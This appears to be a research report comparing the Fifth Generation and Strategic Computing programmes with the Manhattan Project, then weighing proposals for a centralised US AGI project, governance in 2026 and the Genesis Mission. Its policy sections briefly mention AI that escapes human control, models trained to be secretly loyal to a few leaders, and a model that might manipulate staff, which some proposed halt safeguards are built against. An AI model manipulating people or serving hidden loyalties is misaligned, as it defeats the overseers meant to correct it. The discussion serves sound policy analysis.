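Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted the country to pioneer a new kind of computer, so it founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to lead the work. According to an evaluation of the project by Feigenbaum and colleagues, computer manufacturers and other electronics firms owned ICOT and supplied its researchers. Engineers from rival companies worked together there for a few years and then returned to their employers.

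*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the budget at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Spread over 11 years, the budget was less than 0.002% of Japan's GDP a year, so the project was far smaller than the Manhattan Project, even as a share of the economy. But it was more centralised in one respect, because ICOT committed nearly everything to a single technical approach.

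That approach was logic programming. In a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer writes facts and rules rather than the list of instructions used in most programming languages, and the computer works out what follows from them. Given that Anna is Ben's parent, Ben is Carla's parent, and a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can conclude that Anna is Carla's grandparent. Each such step is a logical inference. If several rules might lead to an answer, a parallel computer, which splits a job among many processors, could in principle try them at the same time. ICOT's leaders therefore hoped logic programming would connect artificial intelligence with parallel computing.

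The connection was harder than they had expected. Ordinary Prolog tries one rule and, if that leads nowhere, goes back and tries another. This search is difficult to coordinate across hundreds of processors. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes how Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist visiting ICOT, developed a version of the language in which each rule begins with a test and the computer commits to the first rule whose test succeeds. This made parallel programs more practical, but programmers lost the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for reasoning.

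ICOT then created its own parallel logic language, KL1, and wrote an operating system in it. The project also produced five models of parallel computer, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Feigenbaum and colleagues report that the system reached 150 million logical inferences per second, within the planned range.

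People considered the project a failure even though it met its speed target, because fast inference did not produce the intelligent machines that MITI had led them to expect. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that the applications were only demonstrations, which no customers used. The manufacturers became disenchanted because they saw no stream of useful applications and because Prolog was outside mainstream programming.

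The rest of the industry had also moved in another direction. Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) discusses the criticism that ICOT naively tried to leapfrog ordinary microprocessors while they were getting faster every year. If a special-purpose computer starts with a tenfold advantage and ordinary processors improve by 50% a year, the advantage disappears in less than six years, about half the length of the project. At a workshop evaluating the project in June 1992, most speakers thought the language and operating system more important than the hardware, according to Shapiro (1992). They seemed to agree that the software had less influence because it ran only on ICOT's special machines.

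That month the government offered the software free to anyone. Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reproduces a New York Times report that treated the offer as a sign that Japanese industry had little interest in the technology. ICOT's research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, complained that critics had called the project reckless ten years earlier and were now attacking it for missing its grand goals. In a preface to the workshop reports, Uchida and Fuchi described the free release as a contribution to world computer science and said the project had completed its prototype.

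The best defence of the project is that it trained people. Tick, an American researcher who worked at ICOT, thought its most overlooked success was training a generation of computer scientists. Engineers there could discuss their work with people from rival companies, universities and other countries, which was unusual in Japanese firms in the early 1980s. Many earned doctorates and several became professors. The New York Times report says hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers were trained. That is far more than Ishikawa's 100, but the difference may arise because companies regularly replaced the staff they sent and the project also involved engineers who stayed at the companies. *Fifty Years of Prolog* also credits the project with building expertise in parallel computing, computer architecture and programming languages.

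Much of this praise comes from people with a stake in the project. Uchida and Fuchi had invited evaluations from foreign researchers who collaborated with ICOT, and Tick had received a grant to work there. The workshop's speakers wanted MITI to keep ICOT open, and Shapiro, whose own language had influenced the project, joked that the workshop was psychological warfare by the "Logic Programming Mafia" against two visiting MITI officials.

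Evidence from outside that circle partly supports the defence. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that the project helped spread knowledge. They considered a temporary institute with borrowed staff an effective solution in a country where researchers rarely changed employers, but doubted that it was a model for later projects. Foreign governments also copied parts of the arrangement. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, says that the project's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research, at a time when there was little contact between European companies and universities.

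However, these benefits did not depend on building a new kind of computer. Tick concedes that manufacturers could presumably have learned to design processors by working on conventional ones. He recommended that Japan set up a permanent institute of computer science, which could train people and connect companies without having to deliver advanced products by a deadline.

### Strategic Computing

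The Fifth Generation alarmed many members of the US Congress, which helped the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) win money for its own programme, Strategic Computing. DARPA funds risky research for the US military, mostly through contracts with companies and universities. The main account of the programme is *Strategic Computing*, by the historians Roland and Shiman (2002). DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its funding before they had finished, and they never got full access to the agency's records.

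DARPA's accounts show that it spent $1,000,417,775.68 on Strategic Computing. The figure is not exact, because secret funds also passed in and out of the budget, but a former DARPA manager told the historians that the two flows were about equal. The programme cost roughly $100 million a year, or about 0.002% of US GDP. The Manhattan Project's share at its peak was about two hundred times larger.

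The plan resembled a pyramid. At the bottom were shared tools and services, such as one that manufactured chips to researchers' own designs. Above them came better chips, then parallel computers, then AI software for vision, speech and reasoning. Three military demonstrations would combine these technologies:

| Demonstration | Intended user | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle that could drive itself | Army | DARPA cancelled it, although related research vehicles continued |
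| A computer assistant for fighter pilots | Air Force | It produced some useful components before DARPA cancelled it |
| Software for managing naval battles | Navy | The Navy adopted two planning systems |

The naval systems were expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and they were fully working by the late 1980s. DARPA had built a basic version and improved it as the Navy gained experience, rather than fixing all the requirements in advance. A later planning program, DART, helped the Army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Some people have said that DART alone repaid everything the programme spent on AI.

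Speech recognition also did well. By late 1989, one system could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy, at close to the speed of normal speech. Researchers shared a library of recorded sounds and met every year to test their systems on samples DARPA supplied, so they could see which methods were improving.

The self-driving vehicle depended on computer vision, and no one found a reliable way for a computer to interpret a scene from millions of pixels. DARPA also wanted a general expert system that could be adapted to many tasks. Researchers developed its separate abilities, such as following chains of rules and reasoning with uncertain information, but could not combine them in one program. The AI researchers also could not make good use of the powerful parallel computers from another part of the programme. One of the self-driving vehicles that Carnegie Mellon University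 put on the road used a laptop that did not come from Strategic Computing.

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". This was partly because the two people who started it disagreed about how to run it. Robert Kahn, who led DARPA's computing office, wanted to build up the basic technologies and see what they made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted specific military products with dates, because Congress and the armed forces would pay for those. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* suggests that Cooper also recognised how uncertain the research was, but believed DARPA had to make such promises to get a larger computing budget. The published plan included both Kahn's pyramid of technologies and Cooper's timetable without reconciling them.

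Both men left in 1985, and later managers kept changing the plan. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI research, wanted to make one contractor responsible for joining the parts together, but left before the idea was properly tried. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office, reorganised the programme and then spent much of his time fighting budget cuts. His successor, Jack Schwartz, cut AI funding and favoured work that was already making progress, mainly on parallel computers. Seven people led DARPA itself between 1983 and 1993, one of them as acting director, whereas Groves ran the Manhattan Project for all but its first few months.

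By the end of the 1980s, the programme's most influential manager, Stephen Squires, wanted a computer that could perform a trillion operations per second. DARPA stopped talking about machine intelligence and moved the work into a wider federal effort on high-performance computing. That effort reached the speed Squires wanted, and parallel computers became one of Strategic Computing's most visible successes, but the company that built its best-known machine filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

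Roland and Shiman doubt that better management would have saved the original goal. They argue that a manager can coordinate a complex project such as the Apollo spacecraft when all the components exist or are within reach, because extra money and effort can fix the ones that fall behind. Strategic Computing needed components that nobody had yet invented, and no plan could specify how they would fit together. The failures in vision and general expert systems support this view, because they happened despite years of DARPA funding. But the plan changed so often that nobody can know how much steadier leadership would have achieved.

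### When a single command helps

All three programmes had central funding, but they differed in most other respects:

| | Manhattan Project | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | One secret budget | One ministry | One agency |
| Command | One general | One institute | One agency with frequently changing plans |
| Staff | Many employers, three main sites | One institute, with staff on loan from firms | Companies and universities around the country |
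| Technical approach | Several methods for the same task | One main approach | Separate research on each component |
| Secrecy | Very strict | Open publication | Mostly open, with some secret funds |

The Manhattan Project suggests that a single command helps when the goal is clear, the basic science is known, and the main difficulty lies in engineering or production. Groves could decide how to divide money and workers among the plants because everyone agreed on what the plants had to make. Uranium-235 from any of them was equally useful. The science was incomplete, since Los Alamos still had to work out how to make implosion work, but physicists had good reason to think a bomb was possible and had more than one way to build it.

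A clear goal was not enough by itself. A self-driving vehicle is almost as definite a goal as a bomb, but in the 1980s no one knew how to make a computer interpret camera images. ICOT also had a precise target for inferences per second and reached it. But the target measured only the part of the problem that engineers knew how to solve, and the connection between fast inference and useful intelligence remained a guess.

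Differences within the two computing programmes also fit the pattern. ICOT succeeded in building parallel machines and an operating system, and Strategic Computing succeeded with naval planning, where expert systems already worked reasonably well. Speech recognition is a partial exception, because its science was far from settled. But DARPA mostly supplied common tests for it and let several groups compete, which is closer to a distributed effort than a single command.

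The Manhattan Project's methods were also alternatives to one another, so one could fail without stopping the others, whereas Strategic Computing's vehicle needed all its components to work. ICOT's approach was in one way even riskier, because nearly everything it did depended on logic programming.

Stine contrasts energy research with the bomb and Apollo, for which the government was the only customer and could accept a very high price. New energy technology had to compete in the market and limit environmental damage, and its supporters had goals that sometimes conflicted. The Fifth Generation faced a similar problem, because manufacturers had to sell its computers. A ministry could order ICOT to build them, but customers could keep buying ordinary machines, which were becoming faster and cheaper.

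The computing programmes may have failed because they were too small. Three cases are too few to rule this out, especially when their spending differed so much. But more money could not have supplied everything they lacked, because computers later became good at vision and translation mainly through neural networks trained with amounts of data and computing power that did not exist in the 1980s. A budget two hundred times larger might have sped up the work on chips, but much of the money would probably have gone to expert systems and logic programming.

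A government deciding whether to start a crash programme needs a way to judge whether the science is ready. One test is whether researchers can calculate from established results that the goal is achievable and roughly what it would take. Frisch and Peierls had done this for the bomb two years before the Army took over, although their estimate of the uranium needed was too low. In 1983, nobody could calculate how many rules or inferences per second a computer would need to understand a conversation or recognise a road.

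## The proposal for a single American AGI project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to set up a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to study relations between the two countries, and most of its other proposals that year concerned trade, investment and sanctions. The AGI programme came first in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024).

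The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest minds at every task. It recommended that Congress fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, so that they could start building without waiting for a new vote each year. It also recommended that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for US defence orders, which would require suppliers to fill orders for that equipment before any lower-rated ones.

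Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay in an AI policy newsletter, explains that this rating would put the government first in line for every chip Nvidia sells, for chips already running in American data centres and for electrical transformers, but would not let it seize private property. The essay also points out that the commission's report of nearly 800 pages gave no reasons for the programme. The commission did not name a leader, mention merging the companies or explain who would choose among their methods. Contracts with several companies could support several rival projects, so the best-known official call for an AI Manhattan Project is not clearly a call for a single project.

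In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily", Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might form a joint venture with the government, or work for it as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He did not expect the army to employ the researchers.

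Aschenbrenner presented the single project mainly as a forecast. He compared it with the spring of 2020, when American officials played down Covid-19 for weeks and then Congress suddenly approved spending of more than 10% of GDP. In his account, a frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories, would have a similar effect.

### How large a training run could it make?

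Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for Epoch AI what such a project could do. They assumed that the government would start it, that private computing power would come under one organisation, and that spending would reach the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Moon programme. The Manhattan Project's peak share would be about $122 billion a year in today's economy. For the Moon programme they used NASA's entire budget, about half of which went to Apollo. That budget was about 0.8% of GDP, which gives $244 billion.

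Their first calculation takes the higher figure and spends it for three years. Hardware gets 80% of the money, and each dollar buys 30% more computing speed every year. In the first year, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The chips then train one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilisation and in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their speed:

$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) ≈ $780 billion at first-year prices

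780 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second

1.7 × 10^22 × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The second calculation extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers. It gives 27 million H100-equivalents, which Berg and Ho convert into about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The same chips would provide 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP with the utilisation and arithmetic of the first calculation. Their headline figure is 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027.

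They estimate that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the national run would be about 9,500 times larger, which they round to 10,000. They also give a multiple of 10,000 for the first calculation, but its result of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP is only about 5,700 times GPT-4's total.

The power figure is the less reliable part of the estimate. Berg and Ho think the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. That comes to 0.27 kW for each H100-equivalent, a fifth of what an actual H100 needs with its cooling and servers. They assume that hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient every year, and at that rate a fivefold gain takes nearly five years. A project that relied on older chips would need much more electricity. For supply, they cite 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project's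 orders priority.

The private sector has grown a great deal since they made the estimate. This table compares their national run with some actual and possible ones:

| Training run | FLOP | Compared with the national run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1/9,500 |
| Grok 3, the largest known in July 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | 1/500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 10^27 | 1/200 |
| 100 days at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, end of 2027 | about 3 × 10^28 | 1/6 |

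The Fairwater figure is based on Lee's projection that the site will be able to complete more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, and is doubled to account for 8-bit arithmetic. Microsoft is unlikely to give the whole site to one run. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, private developers would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in early 2030, a little over two years after the national project.

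Money no longer separates them. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would make about $764 billion of capital investments in 2026. Some of that goes on buildings abroad and on things other than AI, but the total is more than three times the $244 billion in the estimate.

The country probably has enough chips too. The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI compute, which would have been about 14.5 million H100-equivalents in March 2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the doubling time of world capacity at seven months, while *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, puts it at nine. At either rate, the United States passed 27 million in autumn 2026, a year before the national project was supposed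 to need that many.

Those chips belong to competing companies, are spread across many sites and are often in use answering customers' questions. Pooling them would interrupt that work, and a government that bought new chips would compete for the same factories' output. A DX rating would give its orders priority but would not increase the supply of chips. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out the effect of such demand on prices. They also note that developers need time for smaller experiments before a very large training run, a delay that no budget can entirely remove.

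### Would one project be faster?

Supporters of a single project want to combine the best scientists and every available chip. Berg and Ho calculate that, even without extra money, putting the country's AI compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar's 2024 study for Forethought is the fullest analysis of whether a single Western project would be wise. They doubt that pooling compute would necessarily increase America's lead, because a merger might lead China to combine its own laboratories. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips.

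Davidson and Hadshar admit that China may not have the chips to keep up. In that case, centralising would increase the American lead. Chessen and Martell (2025) are more worried, arguing in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that a contest to build power stations and data centres suits China, which planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and that China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. But by 2026 China's Horinger site had reached only 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, so extra electricity had not yet made up for the lack of chips.

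### Would it be harder to steal from?

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot protect its weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service. His proposed measures include strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in rooms built for handling secret intelligence, and government protection of data centres. He considers security alone enough reason for a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a more cautious RAND finding that companies may be unable to prevent theft by states without government help.

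The government could help with security without merging the companies. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that it could provide security to several companies, or set strict standards and leave the companies to pay for meeting them. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money for each, but it would also be a more tempting target, and might attract serious attacks before its defences were ready. It could even be easier to infiltrate if it employed more people in more buildings than the separate companies had.

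Davidson and Hadshar expect that centralising would do more to stop small states and criminals from obtaining models than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger reason to try. They concede that they are not security experts and that a single project may be the only way to protect models well enough. If so, much of their case against centralising fails.

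### Would it be able to slow down?

A developer that stops for three months to investigate a worrying sign in a new model may lose its lead to a competitor that carries on. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would handle decisions about when to pause well, but he thinks that leaving them to competing start-ups would be worse. Hastings-Woodhouse sees an advantage in having one project because it can set a single safety threshold for stopping without benefiting less careful companies. She notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

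Davidson and Hadshar agree that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies. They are less sure that the reduction would be large, because regulation could also restrain the companies, and competition sometimes encourages them to publish safety research or expose one another's mistakes. Pausing might also be politically harder for a project created to beat China, even if it had a comfortable lead. The commission's proposal, for example, had the stated purpose of "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

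In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe a way to slow down without a merger. The government would specify in advance when AI systems that do AI research become too dangerous. A company that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing models. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks, and they want the government to prepare the measures before it decides whether to use them.

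A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's analysis raised an objection that does not depend on racing. Each project that builds AGI might build one that turns against people, and a single bad result could be catastrophic, so there should be as few projects as possible. More projects raise the chance of at least one bad result, by the same formula that shows parallel research is more likely to produce at least one success. If each of five independent projects has a 10% chance of producing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

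Davidson replied that one successful project can also save the others. It might find a reliable way to control AI and share it, or demonstrate a danger so clearly that everyone changes course. He would rather have five projects of which two have solved the problem than a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The reader answered that companies rarely give valuable methods to competitors, and that a government that forced them all to adopt one would already be centralising development. Davidson thought his own argument was much stronger for the next few years, but accepted that the balance could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of destroying the world. Their disagreement was therefore partly about how soon AI will be able to do that.

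### Who would control the result?

Aschenbrenner thinks it absurd to let the head of a company command what could be the most powerful weapon ever. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries, but he thinks the special governance arrangements of AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested them. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, rejects much of the nuclear comparison but raises the same concern about individual executives deciding when to release models that could harm millions.

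Davidson and Hadshar's main argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell good products to the public, and their staff have the expertise to notice if a rival does something improper. A project without competitors could keep its best systems for itself. Its leaders could also train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, and few outsiders would be able to find out. If they worked closely with the president, the same small group would control both the government and its most powerful technology, which would make a coup easier.

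A careful design could reduce these risks. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials, and expects private firms to develop civilian uses once the initial danger has passed, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. Davidson and Hadshar would consider letting many companies fine-tune the project's models and sell access to them. But they think such rules would be less reliable than competition, because the government could withdraw them later. A monopoly may face no penalty for breaking its own rules, because its customers cannot move to a rival.

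### Forethought's conclusion

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power. Davidson and Hadshar stress that this conclusion is uncertain and depends heavily on the relative size of the risks. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%. A reader who thinks the chance is much higher, and that a single project would reduce it, could accept most of their analysis and still favour centralising.

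They also expect the quality of either arrangement to matter more than the number of projects. A single project could be accountable to Congress and the public or to almost nobody, and regulation of several projects could be effective or useless. Both arrangements depend heavily on a competent government, so a country that could not regulate five companies would probably also struggle to run one large project.

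Aschenbrenner considers the project inevitable. If he is right, the main choices are its timing and design. Davidson and Hadshar disagree. They argue that rising costs will leave room for fewer developers, but not necessarily only one. If training an AGI costs $100 billion and the market for it is worth $250 billion, two companies that share the market equally would each earn $125 billion and make a profit. A third would push all of them into loss. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies.

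### An Apollo programme instead

Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Martell, who was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, want a large national effort but think the Manhattan Project, which worked in secret on a single weapon, is the wrong model. They expect AGI to be more like a general-purpose technology, useful in medicine, education and business as well as defence, and argue that a country gains most from such a technology by using it widely.

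They argue that secrecy would also damage public trust. By their count, nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but many people still associate it with bombs and invisible radiation. A secret military project could give AI a similar reputation and also alarm China.

They propose a public, civilian programme with seven aims:

- Spread AI through education and through local advisers for small businesses.
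- Build applications that improve people's lives, such as personalised teaching.
- Fund technical approaches that companies neglect.
- Research safety and protection against theft.
- Create national collections of data, including records of how experts solve problems.
- Expand energy production.
- Use diplomacy to avoid a dangerous race with China.

This is much less centralised than Apollo was. NASA had one goal, landing astronauts on the Moon, and could drop anything that did not help to reach it. The seven aims would need different agencies, and no single event like the Moon landing would show that the programme had succeeded. It is a distributed effort with federal money and coordination. That is a reasonable response to uncertainty about which methods will work, and Chessen and Martell present the third aim as insurance in case China succeeds with a different approach. However, it would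 not produce the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run or give anyone the authority to stop the companies.

### Safeguards for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards, based partly on interviews with experts, intended to make AGI development safer if the United States centralises it. She takes no position on whether it should.

The proposal's most important safeguards concern stopping a training run. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run immediately, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Continuing the pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, which would limit the damage a saboteur could do. The person who carries out the order to halt would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The president could also order a halt, but only through that person, because an air-gapped data centre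 cannot have a remote switch.

A civilian board of technical experts would have to approve each major step. Congress would give the board legal authority over the project, which the scientists who advised on the use of the atomic bomb did not have. The developers would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, at four points: before the main training, after it, before staff use the model internally, and before the model receives access to more systems or data. More than a simple majority of the board would have to agree for the project to continue.

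The other five safeguards support these decisions:

- **Information:** teams report dangerous abilities quickly, and staff can dissent anonymously through a representative.
- **Audit:** one team checks compliance, and a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe.
- **Geopolitics:** a group follows rival countries' progress and prepares for events such as the theft of a model.
- **Verification:** a national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
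- **Automated research:** the board sets limits on how far AI may take over the work of developing its successors.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's. If the board applied its rules strictly, the project would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. The president and Congress would then have to accept a delay to a project they had probably created to win a race.

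Her safeguards also deal mainly with accidents and loss of control. She limits the board to technical questions and leaves concentration of power outside the scope of her paper. The proposal therefore addresses the fear that a government project would be reckless in fair detail. It does not answer Davidson and Hadshar's main objection, because a project could pass every safety check and still give a few officials far too much power.

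### What exists in December 2026

The United States has no single AGI project. Several private companies compete to build the most capable models with their own money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts the computing power of five leading developers separately. The period in which Aschenbrenner expected a government project has just begun, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong. So far, the laboratories have not merged and Congress has not provided trillions of dollars.

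The idea still has supporters. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March 2026 that AGI might be better as a government project, but that this did not seem likely on the current trajectory. Ackerman called for public ownership that October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposed both public ownership and central management.

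The government has meanwhile gained considerable influence over when companies release their models. SoylentNews quoted OpenAI's head of national security partnerships as saying in March that the company controlled which models it deployed, but by June that was less clearly true.

An executive order in June 2026 established a voluntary framework for sharing frontier models with the government before release. Just Security explains that the order created no compulsory licence, and that the president could not have imposed one without authority under an existing or new law. But the government could use other laws. That month it banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Timothy Lee (2026) reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that Anthropic had to withdraw its two most powerful models on 12 June.

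Officials were concerned about domestic cybersecurity. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that they chose export controls because these were the strongest tool available at short notice, and that they hardly considered the effect on allied countries. The models returned on 1 July, according to an analysis Lawfare published in October.

OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure and said this should not become the norm. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two cases as proof that the voluntary framework was really a system of prior approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but calls this version of that power arbitrary.

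Officials finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the government decides whether a model is ready for release. Officials had discussed the rules with the largest companies at the White House. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that developers with less access are unhappy.

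On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

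Under the accord, each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent committee of the company's board would then review the results. The accord covers training as well as release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a single method of testing.

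The president announced an AI task force in October, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members met the six signatory companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the January date.

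Set against the six dimensions of centralisation, these arrangements are a long way from Aschenbrenner's project:

| Dimension | Aschenbrenner's project | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Congress provides trillions of dollars | Companies and investors pay |
| Command | One chain of command under the government | Separate chief executives, but the government can delay some releases |
| Site and staff | The core researchers move to a secure site | Researchers work for rival employers |
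| Compute | The project uses every available chip | Each company controls its own supply |
| Technical approach | One merged laboratory | Each company chooses |
| Secrecy | The government guards the models and methods | Companies guard their own, while the government keeps its release rules private |

The government's influence falls mainly under command, where it has a partial veto. Officials can keep a finished model from the public, but the veto does not let them move Anthropic's researchers to Google or combine the two companies' chips for one training run. Through early access to models, the government learns what the companies have built but gets no say in what they build next.

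The accord applies more directly to development, because it covers models during training. But each company sets up its own controls, pays its own auditor and reports to its own board. If an auditor found a serious problem, the accord would give the task force no legal power to stop the training run. The task force would have to persuade the company or find another law to use, as officials did in June.

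## The Genesis Mission

The US government runs one AI programme that its sponsors liken to the Manhattan Project, although its purpose is to speed up science rather than build AGI. President Trump started it on 24 November with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy leads the work. Its stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (McKenzie, 2025), which would take growth of about 7% a year.

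The Department of Energy grew partly out of the Manhattan Project, and its 17 national laboratories include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. He spent 22 years at IBM and led its research worldwide, according to El País' *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026), and now oversees the laboratories and the work of 40,000 scientists. The Biden administration had earlier proposed a similar programme that never got beyond planning, according to the think tank IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*.

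### What the programme does

In early 2026 the department published a list of challenges for AI to help solve. The list now has 26 entries, ranging from fusion power and new materials to cleaning up nuclear waste and digitising old nuclear records. IFP found that most of the challenges came from projects already under way at the laboratories. The challenge of making nuclear power faster and cheaper to build, for example, draws on Idaho National Laboratory's work on digital twins, computer models that copy the behaviour of a real machine or process.

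The teams share the American Science and Security Platform, which connects supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and laboratory equipment. For example, a chemist looking for a new battery material might use a model trained on past experiments to suggest a hundred candidates. A supercomputer would simulate them and rule out most, and a robotic laboratory would make and test the best five. The results would go back into the model, which would suggest the next batch. Gil told Congress in December 2025 that the department had already built some workflows like this (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*).

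A lot of the work is preparing data. Two laboratories may record the same measurement in different units, or leave out the instrument's settings, and a model trained on both sets would learn the wrong patterns. Gil said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that making data downloadable does not make it ready for AI. Teams had brought hundreds of datasets up to standard by November 2026, but he thought a huge amount of work remained.

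None of this requires the government to build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Researchers can use the models that companies provide, and IFP expects many of the challenges to need smaller specialised ones as well. The closest thing to AGI research in the programme is a $30 million award to Argonne National Laboratory for a group that wants to build self-improving models for several sciences. In 2025 Congress had set aside $150 million for steps towards such models, but Zhang explains that most of that work consists of cleaning and preparing data. In October 2026 the department started to call its work "Super Intelligence for science", using the administration's new term for AI in general, but the projects were much the same kind as before.

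Nobody has settled how to tell whether scientific productivity has doubled. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or at whether the country gets $2 trillion worth of research for $1 trillion (Zhang, 2026, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*). Gil has listed computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, how well the models solve problems and whether scientists adopt them. The department could improve on most of Gil's measures without making more discoveries. The nuclear challenge has a better target, to deliver reactors in half the time and cut operating costs by more than half.

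### Following the money

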